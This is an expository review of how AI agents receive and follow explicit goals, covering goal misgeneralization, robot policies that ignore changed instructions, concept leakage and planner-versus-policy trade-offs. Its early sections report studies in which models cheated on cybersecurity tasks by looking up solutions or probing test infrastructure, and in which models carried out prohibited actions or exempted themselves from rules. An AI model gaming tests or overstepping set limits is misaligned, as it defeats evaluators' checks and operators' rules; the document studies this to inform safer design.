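Small differences in the table mean little, because each rate has a large margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, and the task text can't explain it, since the models faced the same scenarios. Part of the gap may reflect ability, because a model that can't do a job honestly has more reason to look for a shortcut, but the willingness to take the shortcut still comes from the model. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved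 in more serious ways.

The written task is therefore incomplete, even for the best models in the table. An agent that leaves another team's files alone usually does so without being told to. Its restraint comes from training, much as Meta Motivo's human-like gait came from recordings. Short instructions work only because the model supplies the rest, and a reader of the task cannot see what the model will supply.

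An operator can try to write down the missing part. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a prompt that was meant to stop them. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

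These failures are not all misunderstandings. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity tasks with a set scope and explicit rules, and didn't prompt any of them to cheat. As The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules and made exceptions for itself. Both models had evidently understood the text, and something else outweighed it. (The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 are a more serious case of the same thing.)

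### Why the Model Spec is not a goal input

Some documents about a model's objectives, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are easy to mistake for goal inputs. The Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. The Spec also contains a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when instructions conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users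 direct the work.

Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec, but editing it does not change a deployed model unless OpenAI trains the model on the new text or someone puts that text in its context. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

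The Spec is closer to the reward function in CoinRun. It records what the designers want, and only tests can show what the model learned from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The CoinRun levels had the same weakness because the coin was always next to the wall.

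A developer could paste the Spec into a system prompt, which would make it a goal input for that run, but the agent might not obey it.

### Keeping the goal outside the model

*Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) proposes choosing an agent's goals from concepts it has already learned, rather than building them through rewards. Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. One could show the alien many kind acts and hope it draws the right conclusion or, if it knew some English, use the word "kindness". In a language model agent, people would state the goal in words and check the wording carefully. The scaffold would add a memory of past events and a control component that keeps the agent on task. Herd does not count Anthropic's constitution, a written set of principles for its models, as a full example because it takes effect through reinforcement learning. The same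 reasoning would exclude the Model Spec.

Such a goal would resemble an entry in a GOAL agent's goal base. An operator could read it, edit it and compare each proposed action with it. But a GOAL agent uses fixed rules to check whether a formula is true, whereas here the sentence's meaning depends on how the language model interprets it. Moving the sentence to another component does not change that. Herd concedes that such an agent pursues its goals "as it (mis)understands them" and adds that their meaning can shift if any part of the network keeps learning.

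Herd answers that words still generalize better than examples, because the surrounding language narrows down what each word means. People can also read the agent's written reasoning and look for misunderstandings. In 2024, Herd would not have trusted language models to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but thought they understood an instruction to let a particular team shut them down for adjustments. Herd therefore favours the modest primary goal "Do what I mean, and check with me". With that goal, the build-cache agent would have asked before it deleted the file. Checking takes somebody's time, and it works only if the agent notices that there is something to ask about.

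A commenter raised a different problem, motivation. A child may know that hitting is wrong because his mother said so, but care only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that engineers would set the goal's value directly, by editing the connections between the concept and the part of the agent that steers its behaviour. This could work for an agent with a critic, but Herd notes that language models have no such steering part. A scaffold can repeat the goal repeatedly, but it can't control how much weight the model gives it, and the results on cheating suggest that this weight varies greatly between models.

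A scaffold can control the text that competes with the goal. If agents drift because they imitate their own record, a scaffold could reduce the drift by starting a new context every few steps with the goal and a list of current holdings, but not the earlier trades. Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues tested this. It would be easy in the fund, where a program can produce the list. In most jobs, the model would have to summarize its own progress, and if it had already drifted, its summary might reflect that.

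## Why does training bypass a goal input, and what prevents it?

Training pushes a network to use its goal input only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions or score. In many training sets the improvement is tiny, because the scene already shows which task comes next.

### How much the goal can be worth

In imitation training, the network receives a state s and a goal g and predicts the demonstrator's action a. Its loss is the average of −log₂ π(a | s, g), measured in bits. The lowest loss it can reach is H(A | S, G), the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the state and the goal. For a network that ignores the goal, the lowest loss is H(A | S). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

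I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G)

This quantity is symmetric. The goal reveals as much about the action as the action reveals about the goal, so

I(A; G | S) = H(G | S) − H(G | S, A) ≤ H(G | S)

Reading the goal can therefore lower the loss by at most H(G | S), the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the scene is known. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) uses this kind of analysis to explain why robots neglect their instructions. If every scene in the recordings comes with only one instruction, H(G | S) is zero, and reading the instruction does not lower the loss.

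Suppose a table has a red key on the left and a blue ball on the right, and 95% of the demonstrations fetch the key. The rest fetch the ball. Then

H(G | S) = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The goal would carry 1 bit of information if both tasks were equally common, but only 0.08 bits if the split were 99% to 1%. A robot that ignored its goal and always fetched the key would also succeed in 95% of tests with the same mix of tasks, so its score would hardly reveal the problem.

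The gain is even smaller when averaged over a whole recording. If a recording has 100 steps and, after the first step, the arm's position shows which way it is going, the goal helps with only one prediction in 100, and the average gain is about 0.003 bits per step. Xu and colleagues point to the same imbalance in real data, where one recording contains many images and actions but only one instruction.

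The bound limits what a network gains from reading the goal, but does not prove that the network will ignore it. *APT* (2026) argues that training from random weights tends to first find a policy that uses only the images, because this policy is simpler and its loss is at most H(G | S) above that of the full policy. This tendency is not proven, but it fits the robot tests. Robots often succeeded without an instruction when each scene had its own task. When ten equally common tasks shared a scene, the instruction could carry up to 3.3 bits, and most of the models used it.

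### A new instruction in the middle of a task

The bound also applies within a single run. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the robot's state reveals its task, a policy that ignores the instruction from then on has exactly the same training loss as one that reads it. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind therefore cannot give the two policies different losses.

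One test used a simulated scene with two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The robot models π0 and π0.5 began fetching one bowl and then received the instruction for the other. When the instruction changed at the start, they followed the new one in 80 of 80 trials. When it changed fifteen steps later, they followed the new one in 2 of 80, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on a bowl.

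The models became less responsive to new instructions when the theory predicts they would. At step 0, nothing in the images showed which task the robot was doing. By step 10, a simple classifier could identify the task from the models' image features with at least 96% accuracy, and the success rate after a change of instruction had dropped to half or less. A second scene gives stronger evidence because it separates two parts of the instruction, the object and the destination. The arm's approach shows early which object it will pick up, but the destination isn't visible from its movement until it is carrying the object. As this would suggest, π0.5 followed only 19 of 96 changes of object at steps 20 and 40, but all 32 changes of destination.

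Li and colleagues expect the same of any input that becomes redundant once a task is under way, including goal images and safety constraints. They tested only simulated arms and two related models, but their proof does not require the goal to be a sentence.

### What steers the agent instead

When the goal input does not fully specify the task, something else determines which goals the agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for reasons the researchers could not explain. They propose that subtle features of the environment act as a second, unofficial goal input, which they call implicit goal conditioning.

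Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how arbitrary such a feature can be, although their agents had no goal input. They trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes to follow up the finding that agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line through either one. On a black background, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. The green channel shows a yellow gem but not a red line, so an agent that relied on that channel would tend to choose the gem and appear to value colour over shape.

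Nobody would have thought to mention colour channels in a goal, and training gave the agents no reason to prefer one channel over another. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was fully competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Retraining with another seed can therefore produce an agent with the same training performance but different preferences, which limits what a test of one agent can establish.

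### Objectives in the actor, the critic and the world model

An agent with several learned parts can encode an objective in any of them. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different proxies for the coin. In another game that Langosco and colleagues tested, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

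A goal input that read "open chests" would have described the reward correctly but not this habit. The same could happen in a planner that relies on a critic to estimate later costs. If the critic had trained on levels with few keys, it would probably assign a low future cost to any state with many keys in hand. The planner would then collect surplus keys, even though the cost function that a person reads contains nothing about keys.

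A world model can have a similar effect through its errors. Let s(a) be the true outcome of a plan a and ŝ(a) the predicted one. The planner minimizes

C(ŝ(a)) = C(s(a)) + e(a), where e(a) = C(ŝ(a)) − C(s(a))

The error e(a) affects the choice just as an extra cost term would. In the earlier grid, crossing the flower bed costs 10 and going around it costs 8. If the world model wrongly predicts that the agent will miss two of the three flower-bed squares, the predicted cost of crossing falls to 6 and the agent crosses. The agent would do the same with an accurate world model if an operator had added a bonus of 4 for crossing.

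Whether such errors are accidents or lasting objectives depends on the world model's training signal. If that signal is prediction error alone, training does not reward the model for making a bad plan look good, and more data should correct the errors. LeCun assumes this kind of separation between the world model and the actor throughout training but does not defend the assumption. In his design, the planner passes gradients back through the world model to compute how the cost changes with each action. A training program that also used those gradients to adjust the world model's weights could reduce the predicted cost by changing the prediction instead of the plan.

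Engineers have some reason for optimism if they train the parts separately. A world model with a narrow training target is less likely to learn to do something else, and training is less likely to produce a second planner in a system that already has one. But a learned part might still do its own job better by searching for something internally, so a module's label is weak evidence of what it does. MuZero lacks this separation because all its parts are trained together.

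### Extra information in readable units

Research on image classifiers has found a related problem. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. A user can read and correct the concepts, but in practice the units that represent them often carry information unrelated to their labels, a flaw researchers call leakage.

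Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false, and the second network, which predicts odd or even from the concepts, should have scored 50%. But the concept units output probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability for "is a 4". The second network used these small differences to score 69%. The concept units had trained without any information about odd and even, so the leak did not require joint training.

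Joint training makes the problem worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labelled units for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably keep that information out of the other two units.

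Information hidden in a concept unit affects editing as well as reading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so training may hide that information in the unit for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information, and the recommendation shifts for reasons unrelated to the grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young", and notes that such leakage is hard to detect because it does not reduce accuracy.

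The obvious fix is to round each concept to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues argue that this makes leakage impossible, provided the two networks train independently on the true concept labels. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. The claims are largely compatible. Rounding prevents a single unit from carrying extra information in intermediate values, but twenty yes-or-no values can still jointly encode information that none of the concepts describes.

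A goal input is prone to leakage mainly when another network sets it. If an operator sets Agent B's colour input to "red", the input holds only what the operator chose. But if a second network sets it to a number between 0 and 1 and the two train together, a value of 0.97 could come to mean "red, and hurry". An operator who replaced it with 1 would then change the agent's pace without knowing it. LeCun's configurator would face the same risk, as would any planner that passes learned sub-goals to a lower-level policy.

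*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage altogether, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to give the right answer when a user sets every concept to its correct value, and allowing extra information as long as these corrections still work. For goal inputs, this protects obedience but gives up completeness. Giving up completeness may be acceptable for a bird classifier, but in an agent, the information left out of the goal input can include things the agent is trying to achieve.

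### Data in which the goal matters

The most direct remedy is to raise H(G | S) by adding demonstrations in which the same scene calls for different actions under different goals. To decide where to add them, *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates I(A; L | S), where L is the instruction, from the trained policy's own actions. The value is low in states where the instruction barely affects what the robot does. *ReSteer* then generates movements that lead from those states into other tasks, and fine-tunes the policy on the policy's own successful attempts.

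Before this method, three leading robot models succeeded at more than 90% of single tasks but only 25% to 40% of the time when the instruction changed partway through. The method added about 10 percentage points in simulation. In a real kitchen scene, its success rate after a change was 2.2 times that of a policy trained only on human demonstrations.

Li and colleagues saw a larger effect on their single pair of tasks. They generated 596 recordings, most of which included a change of instruction. A script moved the arm to the new bowl, and the existing policy finished the task. Ordinary imitation learning on these recordings raised π0.5's success rate when the instruction changed late from 1.2% to 87.5%. The network already had the capacity to follow a new instruction, but its original training data had never required it. Covering every pair of tasks at every stage would take many recordings,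 and the designer has to know which alternatives to include.

The options that require no new data are worse. Amplifying the effect of the new instruction, much as counterfactual action guidance does, achieved a success rate of at most 11.2%. Moving the arm back to its starting pose before giving the new instruction worked in 90% of trials with π0.5 and 84% with π0. Moving the arm directly to a suitable position for the new task worked in 93% of trials with both models. Both repositioning methods restore control over the robot, but the policy remains as unresponsive as before.

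### Rewards for using the goal

A training program can also penalize a network for ignoring its goal, as Lian and colleagues do in LangForce. Written for actions, the reward they add has the form

log p(g | a, s) − log p(g | s)

The reward's average over the demonstrations is I(A; G | S), so it is subject to the same bound. If the scene always determines the instruction, p(g | s) is already 1 and the reward cannot rise above zero. The reward can only strengthen a signal, however weak, that is already in the data.

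The penalty in Q-Align DT, the model that followed target scores most closely, uses a learned value function to check whether the action changes in the right direction when the goal changes. If a cruder penalty only required the action to change with the goal, the network might satisfy it with the wrong change. Agent B, for example, could learn to walk to the red key quickly for "red" and slowly for "blue". Q-Align DT's check depends on the value function being accurate for goals the agent rarely pursued.

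### Making the goal hard to skip

A planner scores every candidate plan against the goal, so it cannot choose without one. Xu and colleagues bring something similar to a learned policy by splitting it in two:

π(a | s, g) ∝ π_prior(a | s) × L(g | s, a)

The first part proposes possible actions from the images, such as several ways to grasp the objects in view. The second scores how well each proposal fits the instruction. This gives the instruction a separate role, and they report better performance with unfamiliar instructions. It helps only if the first part proposes an action that suits the goal, because the second part cannot choose the ball if the first has learned to reach only for the key.

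Li and colleagues instead forced the instruction through a single added token, which they trained to point at the named object in the image. When they hid this token from the part of the network that produces movements, success on trials with a late change of instruction fell from 95% to zero, so the token controlled the robot. In a version that also left the ordinary route from the words open, the token no longer controlled the robot. The robot still succeeded in 93.8% of trials with the token switched off, and when the token pointed at the new bowl while the words named the old one, the arm went to the old one every time.

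The forced route made it easier to see how the goal takes effect, but it did not consistently improve performance. With the first set of recordings, it was not significantly better than ordinary imitation, and on π0 it did worse (46.2% against 62.5%). With a revised set, it followed 92.1% of late changes, compared with 85.2% for ordinary imitation. Most of the improvement over the original policy came from the new recordings, which both approaches used. The forced route also leaves the scene visible, so a network trained on data in which the goal is redundant could still ignore whatever comes through the route.

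### Training where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for revealing situations during training. Ordinary training maximizes the agent's average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead uses an adversary to pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets.

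Suppose a mouse has to find cheese worth 1 point, and the cheese lies in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.02 points of the optimum may produce this mouse. The adversary can fill training with levels from the other 1%, where the loss may approach a full point. The paper proves that ordinary training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the levels that expose that goal are rarer than the tolerance for error. It also proves that an agent within ε of the minimax-regret optimum falls at most ε short of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

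The researchers tested this in three gridworlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% revealing levels to learn the right goal in two of the environments and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most flexible adversary, which edits levels as well as replaying them, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero when it was given the exact regret.

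The exact regret is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the best possible return. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In a keys-and-chests environment like the one above, this made the regret estimate too low in levels with few chests, where the agent rarely got a high return by chance. As a result, agents trained with the flexible adversary did worse than those with ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a level generator that can produce them. When revealing levels were absent from the starting mix, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create them.

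These agents had no separate goal input, but the method should extend to one if the adversary can choose the goal along with the level. An agent that ignored its colour input would have high regret wherever two colours require different routes. An adversary that could build a grid with a red ball and a blue key would also reveal that Agent B treats "red" as meaning "the key". The bound on imitation explains why this should help, since the adversary favours situations where the goal carries the most information about what to do.

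### Swap, blank and contradict

A tester who has only the finished agent can change its goal input and see whether its behavior changes. Inspecting the agent's internals is a poor substitute. In Li and colleagues' experiments, π0.5's attention to the instruction stayed at or above 92% of its initial level throughout the task, but the instruction's effect on the movement fell nearly to zero by step 20.

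The basic test is to change only the goal and see whether the agent does the new task. A tester should repeat the swap at several points in the run, because a policy can pass at the start and fail 15 steps later. With ten tasks, each swapped for each of the other nine at five points and repeated ten times, Chen and colleagues' procedure takes 10 × 9 × 5 × 10 = 4,500 runs. Their estimate of I(A; L | S) takes less work and correlates strongly with success after a swap, but it measures only whether the instruction changes the action. An agent that responded to each instruction with a different wrong action would score well on it. Even passing every swap doesn't establish what the goal means, since Agent B does so on grids where red objects are always keys.

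Blanking the goal shows how much the agent can do without it. If performance barely changes, the scene or a habit is enough to produce the behaviour, so ordinary success rates are weak evidence that the agent follows the goal. A large drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the agent may rely on the goal or may fail only because an empty input is unfamiliar. Testing with random goals or goals from other scenes helps to separate these explanations.

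Contradiction tests set the goal against something else that might be steering the agent. The tester can name an object that demonstrations in the scene rarely involved, penalize an old habit, or send conflicting goals through two routes, as Li and colleagues did with the words and the token. For a planner with a critic, the tester can reverse one term of the cost function and check whether the plans reverse too. Of the three tests, only this one checks for objectives outside the goal input, and it finds only those the tester thought of. An agent that goes to the red object regardless of habit, layout or distance may still prefer the green channel, and another agent trained from the same code may not share that preference.

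## What do explicit objectives cost in performance?

An explicit objective can make an agent slower and lower its success rate, and someone has to supply the labour or data for extra parts such as a world model. These drawbacks vary by design. A goal-conditioned policy is about as fast as any other trained policy, since it needs only a pass through a network. Planners are slower because they have to search before every action. A latent planner needs no demonstrations of each task, but a classical planner needs an expert to describe its world.

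### What has to be equal

A fair comparison gives both agents the same tasks, training data and information about the goal, uses networks of similar size, and reports the time per decision. Few published comparisons do all of this, and differences in setup can greatly affect the results. LeWM solved 98% of Push-T trials in tests by Strohm and colleagues, but 59.4% in *LaLa-World*, where Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it under their own settings.

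Comparing two results from the same paper can also mislead. LaLa-World, a latent planner, succeeded in 46.9% of trials on a placing task in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. A policy that the researchers built from the same network succeeded in 57.3% of RoboCasa trials. The difference doesn't show how much planning reduces performance, because the planner had never trained on RoboCasa, the policy had 50 demonstrations per task, and the two were tested on different sets of tasks.

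### Seconds and minutes per action

The researchers who built V-JEPA 2-AC compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot policy that can also take a goal image and had trained on far more robot recordings. Octo succeeded in 15% of trials on the cup task and 10% on the box task, while the V-JEPA 2-AC planner succeeded in 80% and 65%. The explicit design was clearly more successful here, but newer policies are much stronger than Octo, so this comparison doesn't show whether explicit designs still do better in 2026.

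The same study put a video-generating world model, Cosmos, into a similar planner. The planner took four minutes to choose each action with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. With Cosmos, it never moved the cup or the box to its destination.

Much of that delay comes from generating video rather than from having a cost function. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing LaLa-World with a generative model that used the same image encoder, training data and cost function. Both predictors had about 0.8 billion weights. After up to 12 hours of training on eight processors, LaLa-World's planning score was 59.4% and the generative model's was 48.0%. LaLa-World also planned 2.9 times as fast as the generative model when that model refined each prediction in one step, and 13.9 times as fast when it used five. More steps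 might have improved the generative model's score, but the researchers estimated that testing it with 50 would take about 25 days.

Even a fast planner is slow compared with a policy. *DreamPlan* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in speed on two real robot arms that had to straighten a rope, fold a cloth and reposition a toy's arm. In the planning version, a vision-language model proposed several actions, a video model generated the outcome of each, and GPT-4o picked the outcome closest to the goal image. In the policy version, the researchers first used such comparisons to train the vision-language model, which then chose an action directly.

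| Method | Average score (0 to 1) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model without extra training | 0.33 | not reported |
| Planning with 4 candidates | 0.48 | 926 seconds |
| Planning with 8 candidates | 0.50 | 2,606 seconds |
| Trained policy | 0.60 | 1.1 seconds |

The trained policy was more than 800 times as fast as the quicker planner. The evidence that it also performs better is weaker, because each method had only ten trials per task, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 is three successes in thirty trials. A policy could plausibly beat the planner it was trained from, because the planner could only choose among the untrained model's proposals, while training improved the proposals.

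### A policy that did better without its goal

Explicit subgoals can also reduce success. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, October 2026) studies long robot tasks that divide into known steps. The usual method gives the current step as a subgoal to both the policy and the critic, but *VADAR* gives it only to the critic. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which a robot assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it, the policy without the subgoal learned more smoothly and ended with a higher success rate than the policy that always received the correct subgoal. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the sudden change of input between steps disrupts the policy.

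The result does not hold everywhere. With a different learning algorithm, the two versions performed about equally on Tool-Hang. In a kitchen task, policies that kept the subgoal came close to the best method once the researchers improved the critic and trained the policy to consider later steps. Most of the benefit there came from those two changes rather than from removing the subgoal.

An agent working through a list of subgoals needs to consider later steps because it can complete one subgoal in a way that makes the next one fail. In a tea-making task, a policy trained only on the current step completed "place the kettle" by putting the kettle on the tray without leaving room for the mug. When it then tried to place the mug, it knocked the kettle off the counter. A policy that never saw the subgoal had the same fault if its training rewarded only the current step.

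These experiments provide little evidence about the value of a goal that an operator may want to change. Each policy learned a single task with a fixed set of steps, and the robot's observations may already have shown which step came next. If so, H(G | S) from the earlier analysis of imitation was close to zero, and the subgoal added almost no information. Removing the subgoal also means the operator can't request the steps separately.

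### Where explicit designs come out ahead

A planner's main advantage is that it can pursue a new goal without retraining. The Grounded World Model's large lead over ten robot policies came from such goals. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared planning with goal-conditioned policies more systematically. They trained a latent planner and several of these policies on the same recordings from simulated navigation tasks, then varied their amount and quality.

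With plenty of good data, the policies did very well. The planner needed less data, coped better with recordings of poor behaviour, and generalized better to maze layouts that weren't in the training data. This makes sense because a recording of a robot hitting a wall still shows how walls affect movement, even if it is a bad example of how to reach a goal. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of the planner's cost so that the agent would avoid a pursuer instead of approaching a target. It evaded the pursuer better than the policies did when the researchers made similar changes to them.

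Goal-conditioned policies also have advantages. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive reinforcement learning agents with up to 1,024 layers, without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Such agents usually have two to five layers. Depending on the task, the deeper networks performed between 2 and 50 times as well as four-layer ones. A simulated humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a maze wall.

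A goal input alone does not produce these gains, because standard algorithms with hindsight relabelling stopped improving at about four layers in the same study. But the results are evidence that an agent does not have to give up performance to accept many goals. The main drawback here is the extra computation, since a deeper network takes longer to train and run.

### Amortization

Engineers can recover a planner's lost speed by training a policy to imitate or improve on its choices. This is called amortization, because the computationally heavy search happens during training and that computation is spread over all later decisions. *DreamPlan*'s trained policy and the fast mode in LeCun's proposed architecture are both examples.

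Chess programs have traditionally chosen moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish to evaluate the moves available in positions from 10 million games, then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. To play, the network scored each legal move without looking at any continuation. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but remained weaker than Stockfish.

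Besides being weaker, the network could fail to finish games it was winning. In a winning position, many moves may keep the chance of winning near 100%, so the network could keep switching from one winning plan to another. The researchers added a rule that let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A search that looks ahead to checkmate can identify which moves make progress.

Amortizing planning into a trained policy saves time only if the objective changes rarely enough. If training the policy takes 10 hours, it makes up that time after 39 decisions compared with the quicker planner in *DreamPlan*, which needs about 15 minutes per decision. Compared with V-JEPA 2-AC, which needs 16 seconds per action, it takes about 2,250 actions. An operator who changes the objective more often than that would spend less time waiting for the planner than for the policy to retrain.

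A new goal does not always require new training. The policy in *DreamPlan* still takes a goal image, so an operator can ask for a different fold in the cloth. But the rule for comparing outcomes with the image is now in the weights. In the planning version, someone could add "and keep the cloth off the floor" to GPT-4o's instructions, and the planner would use the new rule for its next decision. With the trained policy, they would have to generate new comparisons and train it again. The chess network is even less flexible because its only objective is the one in Stockfish's evaluations. Getting it to keep as many pawns as possible would require new labels for its training positions.

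### Prediction without a cost function

Another way to reduce the performance loss is to have a policy predict future states, as a planner does, but without the search. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a latent world model to the robot model π0.5. The world model predicts several future states from the camera images and the instruction, and the part of the robot model that produces movements uses these predictions as an extra input. On the longest tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, success in randomized scenes rose from 67.4% to 79.2%. The prediction added only about 70 milliseconds per decision.

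Some of that 11.8-point gain may come from the new model's additional training on videos and robot recordings rather than from prediction. A better-controlled test left out the videos and used the same robot data and training budget with and without the world model. The world model raised the success rate from 65.5% to 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, camera positions and instructions. On LIBERO, the difference was only 0.2 points.

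The instruction remains the only goal input. *PLaW-VLA* predicts one likely future for the instruction and generates movements to go with it, whereas a planner compares the outcomes of several candidate actions. Nothing scores the predicted future, so an operator can't add a penalty for coming near the vase. The operator can still change the instruction, but as with any other VLA, the change may not affect the network's output.

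In *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how different amounts of prediction affect performance. They trained three related systems on the same robot demonstrations of RoboCasa tabletop tasks. All three learned to predict video during training but differed in what they predicted while controlling the robot.

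| System | Predicts at run time | Milliseconds per series of movements | Success with 10% of the data | Success with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Movements only | 197 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| LAWA | Movements and short codes for coming changes | 339 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| Joint-WAM | Movements and future video | 593 | 64.1% | 78.8% |

Prediction at run time helped most when demonstrations were scarce. Li and colleagues call LAWA's codes "intentions", and the codes do influence the arm, since adding random noise to them reduced success from 80.8% to 52.2%. But unlike a BDI agent's intentions, these codes were not written by a person and are not readable, so an operator could not replace one with a chosen goal.

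The codes may even have weakened LAWA's response to language. LAWA had the highest average success rate of the three systems on LIBERO-Plus, at 74.4%, but the lowest when only the wording of the instruction changed. It succeeded in 62.8% of those trials, compared with 76.9% for Fast-WAM and 91.8% for Joint-WAM.

Another kind of hybrid leaves more of the objective open to editing. Saxena and colleagues left a trained policy unchanged, had it propose four sequences of movements, and had a critic choose one. Success rose from 23% to 55% on the tea-making task and from 32% to 77% on Tool-Hang. The critic makes a separate estimate for each subgoal and combines the estimates with weights, much as successor features do. An engineer could in principle change those weights between runs, but the researchers did not test this. The system also has to check during the run which subgoals are complete.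 Its estimates reflect how the robot behaved during training, so they may be unreliable under new priorities.

### The world model inside a general agent

These comparisons treat a planner as having a world model and an ordinary policy as lacking one. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this distinction does not hold for sufficiently capable agents. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain an approximate model of how its environment works, and an outsider can recover that model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

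In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a step to the right succeeds 70% of the time. The agent must attempt the step ten times, aiming for either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes", and must indicate its choice with its first action. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A capable agent will therefore switch goals when k goes from 6 to 7, and from this an observer can infer that the step succeeds roughly two thirds of the time. With n attempts, the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

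The theorem allows the agent to make mistakes, as long as its chance of achieving each goal is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. But it assumes a fully observable environment with a finite number of states, and it requires goals with more than one step. An agent that is good only at immediate goals need not contain a model of this kind.

For an agent that meets these conditions, the supposed gap is partly about where the knowledge is stored. A general policy has to learn how the world works, so a designer who leaves out the world model still needs data about the world. A narrow policy may be cheaper to build partly because it can do without this knowledge. The remaining advantage of a separate world model is that engineers can give it a new cost function directly, whereas recovering a usable model from a policy's choices could take a vast number of queries.

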